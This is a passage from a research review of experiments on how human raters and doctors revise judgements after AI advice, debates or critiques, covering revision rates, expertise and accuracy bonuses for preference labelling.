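Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who dealt with a consultant it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no detectable change. Both papers publish enough figures for us to work out the two revision rates:

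| Experiment and format | Wrong answers corrected (b) | Right answers abandoned (h) | b/h | b/h needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% | 3.3 | 0.7 |

Judges corrected no more of their mistakes after a debate than after a consultancy. Debate did better only because judges kept more of their right answers. This makes sense if people tend to give in to a competent case that nobody answers. A judge who is right may not be able to think of a reply to a clever objection, and in a debate the other adviser supplies one. But the other adviser also defends the judge's answer when it is wrong, which may be why debate didn't raise the correction rate.

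Both comparisons have weaknesses. Rahman and colleagues ran the debates after the consultancies and invited back only 51 of the 68 judges, chosen for thoughtful engagement and well-expressed reasoning. The debate judges therefore had more practice and were more carefully selected, although their first answers were hardly more accurate. Carro and colleagues avoided that problem by assigning each person to one condition, but their debate readers earned an average of £16.93 an hour and their consultancy participants £11.48.

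The debate readers in the second experiment also started ten points lower, so they had more mistakes to correct, and some of their gain could be regression to the mean. It can't be much, because if people had merely re-guessed, abandoning wrong answers at the same 11% rate as right ones, accuracy would have risen by about two points, not 16. The small sample is a more serious limit. The change in accuracy was about 19 points better with debate than with consultancy, but the standard error of that difference is about nine points, so the true advantage could be small or very large.

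### Confidence before and after

Rahman and colleagues also divided their judges by initial confidence. In consultancy, judges whose confidence was below 40 abandoned 40.7% of their right answers, while those above 70 abandoned 26.7%. The more confident judges also corrected fewer of their mistakes (41.9% against 53.6%). In debate, low- and high-confidence judges abandoned right answers at similar rates (11.8% and 13.1%), but the high-confidence judges corrected only 33.3% of their mistakes, against 61.5% for the low-confidence judges. Because debate judges abandoned few right answers at either confidence level, the main effect of higher confidence seems to have been that they kept more of their wrong ones. The low-confidence group was small, so these rates are rough.

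In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people with lower initial confidence gained about four points more from debate than people with higher confidence, whichever confidence cutoff the researchers used. The difference was not significant at any cutoff, so these data give weak support for saving money by sending critiques only to hesitant raters.

Confidence stated after reading the argument is more useful, provided that the rater has heard both sides. After reading a debate, people judged correctly 61.3% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when they stated a confidence of at least 75. Confidence is less reliable after consultancy, in which the rater hears only one side. Carro and colleagues found that consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 but did not change accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured the same problem with the Brier score, the average squared gap between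 stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The score worsened from 0.27 to 0.34 after consultancy and improved from 0.27 to 0.23 after debate. A developer who gives more weight to confident raters' labels would therefore be misled when a one-sided critique had produced that confidence.

### Voting against talking it over

Several raters usually judge the same pair, so a project must also decide whether they should discuss a debate after reading it or simply vote. Carro and colleagues tried both. In one condition, 127 people read a debate, answered again, and then chatted in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate. The chat didn't improve accuracy, which was 62.2% afterward, but it raised average confidence from 66 to 71.

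To test voting, the researchers sorted existing participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated what each group would have decided. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by the voter's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any format in the experiment. Weighting beat a simple majority by only two groups out of 72. We also can't easily tell how far voting beats discussion, because accuracy was measured over group decisions for voting and over individuals for discussion. But voting takes no extra rater time once the labels exist, while discussion takes several people's time.

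Conversation helped in Cicero, where Chen and colleagues paired only people who disagreed and had trained them in rules that they could cite against each other. It did not help in the later experiment, where the participants had all just read the same debate about a subject they barely knew, so they had little to tell one another. When raters discuss a disputed preference label, they can pass on knowledge if they share a rulebook or one of them has looked something up. Otherwise, a rise in agreement or confidence afterwards is no sign that the label has improved.

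### Evidence without a verdict

In their fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked which parts of an AI's help people can use safely. The AI assistant split a sentence into its factual claims, searched the web, picked out verbatim quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The team could show raters some of these steps and hide others.

They divided raters from Prolific into ten separate groups of about 72 people. One group worked unaided. Eight saw different selections from the AI's work, ranging from the search results alone to the quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence score together. The tenth saw two full write-ups, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not, which the researchers called a debate. Every group could search the web, and the assisted groups read several warnings that the AI might mislead them.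 The main results concern the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about.

Unaided raters got 67.3% of these sentences right. Raters who saw the search results and selected quotations got 73.3%, and this was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. The gain came from sentences where the AI's hidden verdict was right, and the quotations did no detectable harm on the others. Search results alone made no difference in either case.

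Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict relied on the AI too much. Their accuracy rose a lot where the AI was right but fell by roughly 16 points where it was wrong, which left their overall accuracy only slightly higher, at 69.8%. Raters also relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict with a confidence score. The verdict alone lowered accuracy where the AI was wrong too, but not significantly, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the verdict or the reasoning caused most of the loss.

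These differences between groups match what happened in consultancy. A fluent case for one answer moved people towards that answer whether or not it was right. Raters who saw only quotations had to draw their own conclusions. Jain and colleagues note that a quotation can support the right answer even where the AI misread it. Some of the cases they classed as bad advice may therefore have contained good evidence.

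### Why debate failed to help the fact-checkers

Raters who saw the two opposing write-ups got 64.9% right, which was not significantly different from unaided raters but was significantly worse than raters who saw only the evidence. This result only partly conflicts with the other two experiments. The opposing write-ups did no detectable harm on sentences that the AI got wrong, whereas a single write-up did a great deal of harm. Seeing both sides thus protected people from a misleading case in all three studies, but in this one it failed to help them when the AI was right.

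The most likely reason is that the fact-checkers could search the web, so they had less to learn from two advocates. Judges in the other experiments had only the advisers for information, so almost anything true in a debate was new to them. Carro and colleagues give a similar explanation for why debate helped people in their study but mostly failed to help AI judges, which probably had the facts already.

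The advocates in the DeepMind study were also weaker than those in Rahman and colleagues' study. The DeepMind team hadn't trained its model to argue a case. The team took write-ups that happened to reach opposite verdicts and showed the best-scoring one for each side, so neither responded to the other. The write-ups were about sentences that were difficult for the AI, where the case for the truth may have been no stronger than the case against it. Rahman and colleagues supplied their advisers with reliable sources for the true side and misinformation for the false side, which probably gave the honest adviser better material.

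Length may also have mattered. The paired write-ups contained twice as much text as the next longest form of help, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many raters stopped reading. The lack of rebuttal rounds is a less certain explanation. The workers in Cicero did better with a back-and-forth exchange than with one-shot arguments, but they also spent far longer on it, and the AI judges studied by Elasky and colleagues gained nothing from further rebuttals. None of the three debate experiments varied access to sources, the skill of the advocates and the length of the text separately, so this ranking of explanations is a judgement.

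### From true-or-false claims to pairs of answers

None of these workers compared two chatbot answers, so the results apply best to preference labels that depend on a checkable fact. For these labels, a rater who reads a critique of only the answer they preferred is in the same position as a judge whose consultant disagrees. Whether the critique helps depends heavily on the critic's accuracy. Suppose that crowdworkers who are right 75% of the time respond to objections exactly as the judges in the COVID-19 experiment did, never abandon a label the critic supports, and make mistakes unrelated to the critic's. The formulas for b and h in the previous section then imply that critiques improve the labels only if the critic is right more than about 67% of the time. Accuracy falls to about 65% with a critic that is right half the time. It rises to about 88% with a critic that is right 90% of the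 time, but using that critic's verdicts without paying any raters would give 90%.

A project can instead show the rater a critique of each answer, which is the nearest equivalent of a debate. Based on the two experiments that recorded first judgements, raters should then correct about as many wrong labels but change at most half as many right labels to wrong ones. The benefit would be largest where raters can't check the facts themselves and smallest where they already do.

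The third option is to quote the source and leave out the argument. In the dosage example, the rater would see a line from a prescribing guide that gives the maximum as 15 mg per kilogram and would have to multiply by 12. This is more work than reading a critique that states there is an overdose, and a rater who can't or won't do the calculation gets no benefit. Quoting the source also depends on the rater lacking the information. The DeepMind raters stopped benefiting from quotations once the pool had more practice, so people who know the subject well may gain less from them.

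## Do domain experts revise more appropriately than non-experts?

Domain experts might revise well because, like the pharmacist in the dosage example, they can test a critique against what they know. But they might also trust their own judgement and so discount critiques, including good ones, which would make them revise badly.

We would expect experts to resist bad critiques whether they check them against their knowledge or are merely confident in their own judgement. But experts who check should accept good critiques at least as often as crowdworkers do, while experts who are merely confident should accept them less often. To distinguish knowledge from confidence, a study must therefore measure how often experts reject good critiques as well as how often they accept bad ones.

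### Trained tutors and crowdworkers

The closest comparison of domain experts with crowdworkers is *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific judged whether a tutor's message praised a student effectively. Effective praise names what the student did and credits effort rather than talent, so "good job" doesn't qualify. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist supplied the gold labels. The task is closer to preference labelling than most of the medical evidence, because participants judged the quality of a written reply against guidelines.

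Everyone first completed a short training module on praise, then judged 20 messages under each of five conditions: alone, with a verdict from GPT-4, and with that verdict plus written reasoning, highlighted passages or both. The researchers chose the messages so that GPT-4 was right on 16 of every 20.

| | Tutors | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unaided | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy, with the AI's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
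| Errors where the AI was wrong, unaided | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Errors where the AI was wrong, with its verdict | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Errors where the AI was right, unaided | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Errors where the AI was right, with its verdict | 20.6% | 13.4% |

The tutors followed wrong verdicts less often than the crowdworkers, but they also rejected more of the right ones. Because right verdicts were four times as common as wrong ones, the crowdworkers were more accurate. Averaged over all five conditions, the crowdworkers got 74.7% right and the tutors 71.2%, a significant difference.

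The two groups were about equally good at telling the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones. We can calculate d′ from how often people's final answers agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. It is about 0.4 for both groups, and the groups are within 0.04 of each other in every condition with AI help. The difference was that the tutors were less willing to agree with the AI. If each group had kept the same rates of agreement with right and wrong verdicts, the tutors would have been more accurate than the non-experts whenever the AI was right less than about 57% of the time.

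These tutors may not have known much more than the crowdworkers. They were 22 years old on average and were no more accurate without the AI's help. Because neither group had more errors to correct, the comparison is unusually clean in that respect, but it tests the effect of being a tutor more than the effect of knowing more. The study also didn't record a first judgement before the advice, so we can't work out b and h. The tutors gained less accuracy from the AI, but the test for an interaction between group and assistance was not significant (p = 0.34), so the study doesn't establish that expertise changes how much advice affects accuracy.

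Written reasoning is the part of the AI's help that most resembles a critique. Overall, it made people follow the AI more, whether the AI was right or wrong, but didn't significantly change their accuracy. When reasoning was added to the verdict, tutors and crowdworkers no longer differed significantly in either kind of error. The difference was significant again when people saw reasoning and highlighting together, with tutors wrong on 71.8% of the messages the AI got wrong and crowdworkers on 83.9%. We therefore can't conclude that written reasoning removes the difference between experts and non-experts.

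### Doctors at different levels of seniority

Several medical studies do record a first judgement. In a reader study, doctors diagnose cases without help and then diagnose them again after seeing an AI's answers. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, showed 100 eardrum images to three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents, who classified each as showing one of two diseases or neither. Three months later, the same doctors saw the images again with an AI's diagnoses, 95 of which were correct.

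*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim et al., 2025) analysed the judgements of 22 endoscopists who watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The AI marked suspicious areas with a heat map and was right in about 85% of the judgements. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma et al., 2026), 27 mid-career and 15 senior orthopaedic doctors read descriptions of 40 rare diseases. They then read Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, which gave a main diagnosis, five alternatives and a brief rationale. The main diagnosis was right for 36 of the 40 cases.

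All three papers publish enough counts for us to work out the revision rates:

| Study and group | Right at first | Wrong diagnoses corrected (b) | Right diagnoses abandoned (h) | b/h | b/h needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues, professors | 79% | 75% | 6.4% | 12 | 3.7 |
| Yi and colleagues, senior residents | 65% | 89% | 3.4% | 26 | 1.9 |
| Yi and colleagues, junior residents | 54% | 79% | 7.4% | 11 | 1.2 |
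| Roser and colleagues, experts | 71% | 21% | 5.0% | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Roser and colleagues, non-experts | 68% | 30% | 4.1% | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| Li and colleagues, senior doctors | 59% | 60% | 0% | – | 1.4 |
| Li and colleagues, mid-career doctors | 42% | 46% | 0% | – | 0.7 |

Every group exceeded the ratio it needed to gain from the advice, as we would expect when the advisers were so accurate. But seniority had no consistent effect. The most senior doctors corrected the smallest share of their errors in the first two studies, but in the third they corrected a larger share than the less senior group.

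### What the professors rejected

When the AI contradicted their first diagnosis of an eardrum, professors adopted its answer in 65.8% of cases, senior residents in 84.0% and junior residents in 79.7%. This looks like the stubbornness expected from the confidence argument, and it hurt the professors' accuracy. They started with the highest accuracy but finished at 89.7%, behind the senior residents at 93.8%. Having fewer errors to correct doesn't fully explain their smaller gain, because the AI's help also multiplied their odds of a right diagnosis by only about 2.4, compared with 8 for senior residents and 5 for junior residents.

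Yet the professors had some skill in choosing when to disagree. They reached the right diagnosis in 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected the AI's answer. Junior residents were right in only 8 of 48 such cases, though senior residents did about as well as the professors, with 14 of 30.

We can estimate how the doctors responded to right and wrong advice by combining these counts with the AI's accuracy. The AI contradicted a professor's correct diagnosis 12 or 13 times, and the professors kept their diagnosis in 11 of those cases. Residents abandoned between a third and two fifths of their correct diagnoses when the AI contradicted them. When the AI was right and the doctor had been wrong, professors adopted its answer in about 78% of cases and residents in about 86%. Professors were much better than residents at resisting wrong advice but slightly less likely to accept right advice, so knowledge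 and confidence may both have played a part.

The professors' reluctance also lost them few correct answers. They got 59 of the 76 disputed images right and would have got 61 or 62 right by always giving way. Residents refused less often, but their refusals did more damage. They got 353 of their 423 disputed images right and would have got at least 381 right by always giving way.

This is the best sign in the medical studies that experts are better at telling good advice from bad, but it comes from three professors and only five images that the AI got wrong. The harmful revision rates in the table also overstate the influence of bad advice. Of the 46 changes from right to wrong, 33 were on images where the AI had agreed with the doctor's first diagnosis. For professors, it was at least 13 of 15. Most of these changes were probably ordinary inconsistency between two readings three months apart.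 Some of the gains may also come from learning, since the unaided reading always came first.

### Two studies that point in opposite directions

The endoscopists with more experience of Barrett's oesophagus were no better at telling good advice from bad than chance. They changed their judgement in 16 of 57 cases (28%) when the AI rightly contradicted them and in 5 of 18 (also 28%) when it wrongly did. Non-experts did slightly better, changing theirs in 38% and 29% of cases respectively. Experts were more confident than non-experts whether or not they were right. In interviews, examiners often couldn't say why they had disregarded the AI, except that its answer hadn't felt right.

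Roser and colleagues also report that experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct judgement that the AI supported, but this finding depends on five changes by experts. The two groups also differed only modestly in experience, as experts had treated an average of 33 cases over their careers and non-experts 19. The size of the expert group is in some doubt, because the paper reports four experts but 282 expert judgements, which would fit six people who each watched 48 videos.

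The orthopaedic study shows the opposite pattern. Senior doctors corrected 148 of their 248 errors (60%), while mid-career doctors corrected 287 of 624 (46%). One possible reason is that a senior doctor who fails to think of a rare disease may still recognise it once someone names it. If so, expertise helped these doctors accept good advice, as one would expect from the knowledge argument. However, the interaction between seniority and assistance was not statistically significant (p = 0.10, or p = 0.72 when the researchers fitted an equivalent model in other software).

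That study provides some evidence about how experts accept good advice, but almost none about how they resist bad advice. No doctor abandoned a correct diagnosis, but most doctors at both levels had themselves misdiagnosed the four cases on which the model was wrong, so few had a correct diagnosis to abandon in those cases. The doctors also answered twice on the same day and could remember their first answers, which would have suppressed the random changes that Yi and colleagues' doctors made.

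### Deliberately wrong advice

Experimenters can test resistance to wrong advice by planting errors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

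More experienced readers did much better than less experienced ones when the suggestion was wrong and almost the same when it was right, as we'd expect if they can check advice. But the figures compare mammograms with right and wrong suggestions, not each reader's judgement before and after seeing one, so the very experienced readers may simply have been more accurate on the difficult images to begin with. Even they misjudged more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, although the suggestions' error rate, 12 in 40, was far higher than that of AI systems in clinical use.

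An adviser can also mislead experts by raising no objection. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten professional breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases where the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers they detected (their sensitivity) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. A rater whose wrong label draws no critique might similarly take the silence as approval.

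Randomised trials show that physicians can be misled by language models as well as by image classifiers. One trial gave 44 physicians access to a language model's suggestions on six written cases. One arm received unaltered suggestions, while the other received suggestions with serious errors in three of the six cases and reasoned less accurately. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course evidently didn't protect them fully, but the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether it helped. In another experiment, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI, so deference to machines in particular is unlikely to be the whole problem.

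Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through complex cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them could also consult GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions or asked the model poor questions, but the trial didn't test either explanation. All the participants in these trials were physicians, so the results don't show whether people without medical training would have done better or worse.

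### Advice with reasoning attached

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, studied a situation closer to that of a rater who reads an argument. They recruited 28 doctors, seven at each of four levels: recent graduates of residency training, attending physicians from other specialties, attending haematologists and consultant haematologists. For each of five patients with rare blood diseases, every doctor gave a diagnosis from the admission records, saw the ten diagnoses that ChatGPT-o1 listed as most likely, answered again, read the model's reasoning, and answered a third time.

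The list helped the two groups without specialist training so much that they no longer differed significantly from the haematologists. The haematologists didn't improve significantly, but they had been accurate from the start and had few errors to correct. Seven doctors per group and five cases each are too few to show whether the groups also treated the advice differently.

Adding the model's reasoning to the list produced no significant further improvement. It also didn't help when the list lacked the right diagnosis, and doctors' answers then usually stayed the same or got worse. Yu and colleagues counted unchanged and worse answers together, so we can't tell how often bad advice replaced a right answer. The list alone produced most of the improvement, which suggests that the doctors used the model mainly as a reminder of diseases they hadn't considered. By contrast, a rater choosing between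 two chatbot answers already has both options in view and needs a reason to prefer one.

### People who consider themselves experts

Credentials usually come with confidence, so it is hard to tell which one affects revision. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied confidence regardless of credentials. They asked 455 people from Prolific to make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. They classed people as perceived experts if they were in the top quarter or so by self-rated financial skill.

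Each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. In the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a good option that the participant hadn't chosen. Among people who had received advice on every earlier decision, perceived experts switched to the recommended option 38.2% of the time, compared with 73.4% for everyone else. Part of this gap could have been justified, because a participant who had already chosen one good option gained nothing by switching to the other. But after the researchers adjusted for whether the first choice was good and how confident the participant was in it, perceived experts' odds of accepting the advice were still about a third of everyone else's.

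The advice was always sound, so the experiment can't show whether people who saw themselves as experts would also have resisted bad advice. It does show that people can reject a lot of good advice merely because they think of themselves as knowledgeable. Recruiting raters as experts selects partly for this belief, so a high rate of rejected critiques among them is weak evidence that they checked the critiques.

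The perceived experts also seemed to grow less receptive over time. When their first choice was poor, they accepted 56.7% of the advice early in the session and 41.4% later, though this decline was only marginally significant. It did not occur in a second group, where the AI withheld its advice on two decisions after explaining that it would advise only when this was likely to help. Perceived experts in that group accepted 67.2% of the later advice on their poor choices and reported less mental effort. People who didn't consider themselves experts became slightly less receptive when the AI withheld advice, but the difference was not significant.

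Wolczynski and colleagues found that the effect of withholding advice depended on how skilled people thought they were, but not on how accurate their first choices had been. This result concerns only withholding advice, so actual skill may still affect whether people accept advice in general. Still, it suggests that experiments on critiques should ask raters how expert they consider themselves as well as test what they know.

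### Practice without credentials

Raters can also become experts at the task itself. As the first section described, the Prolific pool in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues had become more accurate by the last round. In that round, the AI's full write-up did harm on the hard sentences, which were the ones the AI was least confident about. The raters didn't need much practice to improve, since someone who had joined every earlier round would have rated roughly 100 sentences on average.

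The break-even condition may explain this, because under it the same advice can become harmful as raters improve, even if they respond to it exactly as before. To test this we need the raters' accuracy on the hard sentences, but the rise from 75.1% to 82.7% is for the full set. Jain and colleagues combined the AI's verdicts on the easier sentences with the raters' majority vote on the hard ones, and the combined accuracy rose from 89.3% to 90.3%. The hard sentences make up about 15% of the set, so the majority vote on them must have improved by about seven points.

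In the earlier round, the full write-up with a confidence score raised raters' accuracy from 71% to 84% where the AI was right and lowered it from about 61% to 46% where the AI was wrong. This is equivalent to raters correcting 44% of their errors in the first case and abandoning about a quarter of their correct labels in the second. On the hard sentences, of which the AI got 60.5% right, the net gain is about 1.5 points. If raters respond the same way after their unaided accuracy has risen by seven points, the gain becomes a loss of about one point.

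The condition correctly predicts that the help would become harmful, but the actual loss was much larger than predicted. In the last round, the write-up lowered the odds of a right label by about 27%, or roughly six percentage points for raters who start near 75% accuracy. Practised raters must have used the write-up less well than before. Perhaps they had become good at searching for evidence themselves and searched less when given a finished verdict, but the study didn't measure this.

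Whatever the cause, these raters had a different problem from the perceived experts. Practice had improved their judgement, but they must have kept deferring to an adviser whose verdicts were often worse than their own, since the adviser could not have lowered their accuracy if they had ignored it.

### How far a diagnosis resembles a preference label

On this evidence, experts tend to resist wrong advice better than non-experts, but in most of the comparisons they also reject more of the right advice. It is unclear whether they are better at telling right advice from wrong. The ear specialists apparently were, the tutors and endoscopists were not, and the mammography experiment can't separate this ability from accuracy. Berger and colleagues found that the most accurate people in a study are no better at using advice than the least accurate, which fits the less favourable results.

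But in most of these studies, experts had little chance to use what they know. A doctor can check a bare verdict such as "otitis media with effusion" only by looking at the image again, and must then weigh the AI's reliability against their own. We expect knowledge to help most when a critique contains an argument whose claims can be checked, as in the dosage example. Image-reading studies may therefore underestimate how well domain experts would handle argued critiques.

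The judgements were fast, which makes an underestimate more likely. The doctors took a median of three seconds per eardrum, with or without the AI. Tutors spent about six seconds on a message when they saw only a verdict and about ten when they also saw reasoning. Raters who compare long research reports may spend most of an hour on one comparison, which leaves time to check an argument.

There are also reasons to be cautious about concluding that experts revise more appropriately. Reasoning did little to help the haematologists, and it moved both tutors and crowdworkers towards the AI's verdict. An expert outside their specialism, like the cardiologist judging a children's dose, may have the confidence that leads people to reject critiques but lack the knowledge to assess them.

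Any comparison between rater pools depends on how accurate the critic is. The advisers in the tutoring study and the three medical reader studies were right 80% to 95% of the time, which favoured people who gave way over experts, who were more reluctant to. A model instructed to argue against every label would be right only when the rater was wrong, which is one time in five for a pool with 80% initial accuracy. The experts' reluctance would then preserve many correct labels.

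Finally, the selection of cases favours those with an agreed answer. Yi and colleagues kept only images on which two specialists had independently agreed, which excluded the ambiguous ones where a professor's judgement might have been most valuable. Ambiguous cases are harder to avoid in preference labelling. An expert who rejects a critique of a chatbot's answer may have spotted a factual error in the critique, or may accept its facts and still prefer the answer, as peer reviewers and philosophers sometimes do when they keep a rating after hearing an objection. We can learn only about the first kind of rejection from the medical studies.

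## Does paying raters for accuracy against gold labels improve their revisions?

Checking a critique takes effort, and a rater on a flat fee earns nothing extra for it. A bonus for matching gold labels should therefore improve revisions if raters revise badly because they don't check, but not if they are unable to. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of the first case.

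### When checking is worth the effort

A person who sees an AI's advice can accept it or work out the answer alone. A right answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and working it out costs effort λ, expressed in the same money. If the AI is right with probability P_AI, accepting its advice is worth on average

P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β

If the person would be right with probability P_H after doing the work, then doing it is worth

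P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ

Comparing the two shows that a rational person accepts the advice when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Because of the last term, people may sensibly follow an AI they know to be less accurate than themselves. Suppose a right label earns 10 cents, a wrong one costs 10 cents, and checking takes 3 cents' worth of effort. The last term is then 3/20, or 0.15, so a rater who would be right 85% of the time after checking will accept advice from any AI that is right at least 70% of the time. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the project gets labels that are 75% accurate from someone capable of 85%. Raising the reward and the penalty to a dollar each shrinks the term to 0.015, and the rater will then check rather than accept this AI's advice.

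Higher stakes don't change P_H, however. If the same rater would be right only 70% of the time even after checking, accepting the answer of an AI that is right 75% of the time is the better choice at any level of pay. Raters also act on their beliefs about the two probabilities, and higher stakes don't correct those beliefs when they are wrong. Someone who thinks a fluent but unreliable AI is right 95% of the time has no reason to check it, however much money depends on the answer.

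A rater who is revising a label can also keep it without checking anything. If the model is extended to include this option, checking is worthwhile when it raises the chance of a right label by more than λ/(γ + β) over the better of keeping and switching unchecked. In the earlier example of the switching rule, an objection left one rater 40% confident in the first label, so switching unchecked would be right 60% of the time. It left a more confident rater at 76%, so keeping the label would be right 76% of the time. If checking gives the right answer 95% of the time, it adds 35 percentage points for the first rater and 19 for the second. With stakes of 10 cents each way and an effort cost of 5 cents, the gain has to exceed 25 points, so only the first rater checks. Doubling the stakes lowers the threshold to 12.5 points, so both raters check.

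When checking takes effort, raters can keep wrong labels as well as introduce them, and a rater who starts out confident needs a larger bonus before checking seems worthwhile. A bonus should make little difference for a pharmacist who knows the maximum dose by heart, because the effort of checking, λ, is close to zero.

### Paying extra for independent work

Holstein and colleagues proposed a second payment, θ, for people who do the work themselves and get it right. The condition for accepting advice becomes

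P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ·P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

and the distortion disappears when θ = λ/P_H. In the example with 3 cents of effort and 85% accuracy, that is about 3.5 cents. A bonus of 10 cents would push the right-hand side above 1, and the rater would then refuse advice even from an AI that was never wrong.

To test the idea, the researchers gave 180 people from Prolific five minutes to name the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs, choosing from 16 options. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or solved the item themselves. One group earned 6p for every right answer. A second earned 3p, plus a flat bonus of 3p if they had chosen to solve the item. A third earned 3p, plus 6p for solving items on which the AI's confidence was low. Nobody could earn more than £1.80 from these payments, so the groups differed in what they were paid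 for, not in how much they could earn.

| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy, all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people were stronger | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI was stronger | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy where the two were equal | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |

With the flat bonus, people accepted the AI's answers less often, but many still used them. On photographs where the AI was stronger, acceptance fell from 73% to 30%, yet accuracy rose. Independent work is unlikely to explain the rise, because most people get these photographs wrong. Many participants must have chosen to solve the item themselves and then entered the AI's answer, as some described in their comments. Overall, people chose to solve and then gave the AI's answer on 45.4% of items with the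 flat bonus and 17.3% without it, though in some of these cases they had reached the same answer on their own.

The payment rule made it profitable to copy the AI's answers under the "solve" option. Holstein and colleagues set the flat bonus by assuming that solving a photograph takes 20 seconds. An honest solver would then finish 15 photographs, get half of them right and earn 45p, the same as someone who accepted all 30 answers from an AI that was right half the time. But a participant who copied the answers as "solved" could get through nearly all 30 and earn up to 90p. A project that paid raters extra for labels reached without relying on a critique would have the same problem, because it couldn't observe how a rater reached a label.

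The targeted bonus did better, especially where people were stronger than the AI, but the evidence for this improvement is weaker than the reported p-value of less than 0.001 suggests. That p-value depends on how the researchers weighted participants. The gain was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and with 60 people in each group, an ordinary t-test would give a t of about 1.4, which is not significant. The fall in acceptance was more than five times as large in standard deviations, so it doesn't depend on the weighting.

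Neither bonus made people better at choosing when to accept the AI's answer. If we compare acceptance where the AI was stronger with acceptance where people were stronger, d′ is about 1.4 without a bonus, 1.2 with the targeted bonus and 0.5 with the flat one. These figures partly reflect the copying, since a participant who copies an answer doesn't count as accepting it. The targeted bonus also increased mental effort, and people who received it finished fewer photographs.

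### Paying for agreement with gold labels

Jain and colleagues ran the experiment closest to this question. They added a bonus to three conditions of their fact-checking study: no help, quoted evidence, and a full write-up with reasoning and a verdict. The bonus equalled a rater's hourly rate and went to those who completed at least six ratings and matched the gold label on at least 80% of them. The gold labels were majority votes among three people with special training in fact-checking.

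The bonus didn't significantly change overall accuracy on the sentences the AI was least confident about. Unaided raters were 67.3% accurate without the bonus and 68.9% accurate with it, while raters who saw quoted evidence were 73.3% accurate without it and 72.4% with it. Raters who saw the full write-up also did slightly worse with the bonus. Raters seem to have tried harder when they could earn the bonus, because they spent longer on each sentence. The extra time was about the same whichever kind of help they had.

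The bonus did improve unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong, from 61.4% to 67.1%. Jain and colleagues point out that these sentences were also harder for people, so the bonus may have helped where extra care could make the most difference. But the result is only just significant (p = 0.049) and is one of many comparisons. The overall figures also imply that accuracy on the other sentences fell by about a percentage point.

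Wrong AI verdicts still misled raters who were offered the bonus. On the sentences the AI got wrong, raters who read the write-up had odds of choosing the right label that were about a third of those for unaided raters offered the same bonus. Without the bonus, the odds were a little under half of those for unaided raters. Paying for accuracy seems to have improved the judgement of people working alone but to have made little difference to those who read a misleading argument.

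With the bonus, the apparent benefit of quoted evidence also fell from six points to 3.5 and was no longer significant. This fits the break-even condition but might be chance, since neither group's accuracy had changed significantly.

The form of the bonus may partly explain its weak effect. Raters completed about 14 sentences an hour, so a rater judged on one hour's work had to get at least 12 right. A rater with 68% accuracy has about a 13% chance of doing so. Working hard enough to reach 75% raises that chance to 28%, so the extra seven points of accuracy are worth only about 15% of an hour's pay. A rater with 68% accuracy could even raise their chance of a bonus to about 38% by stopping after the minimum of six sentences, because luck matters more in a small sample.

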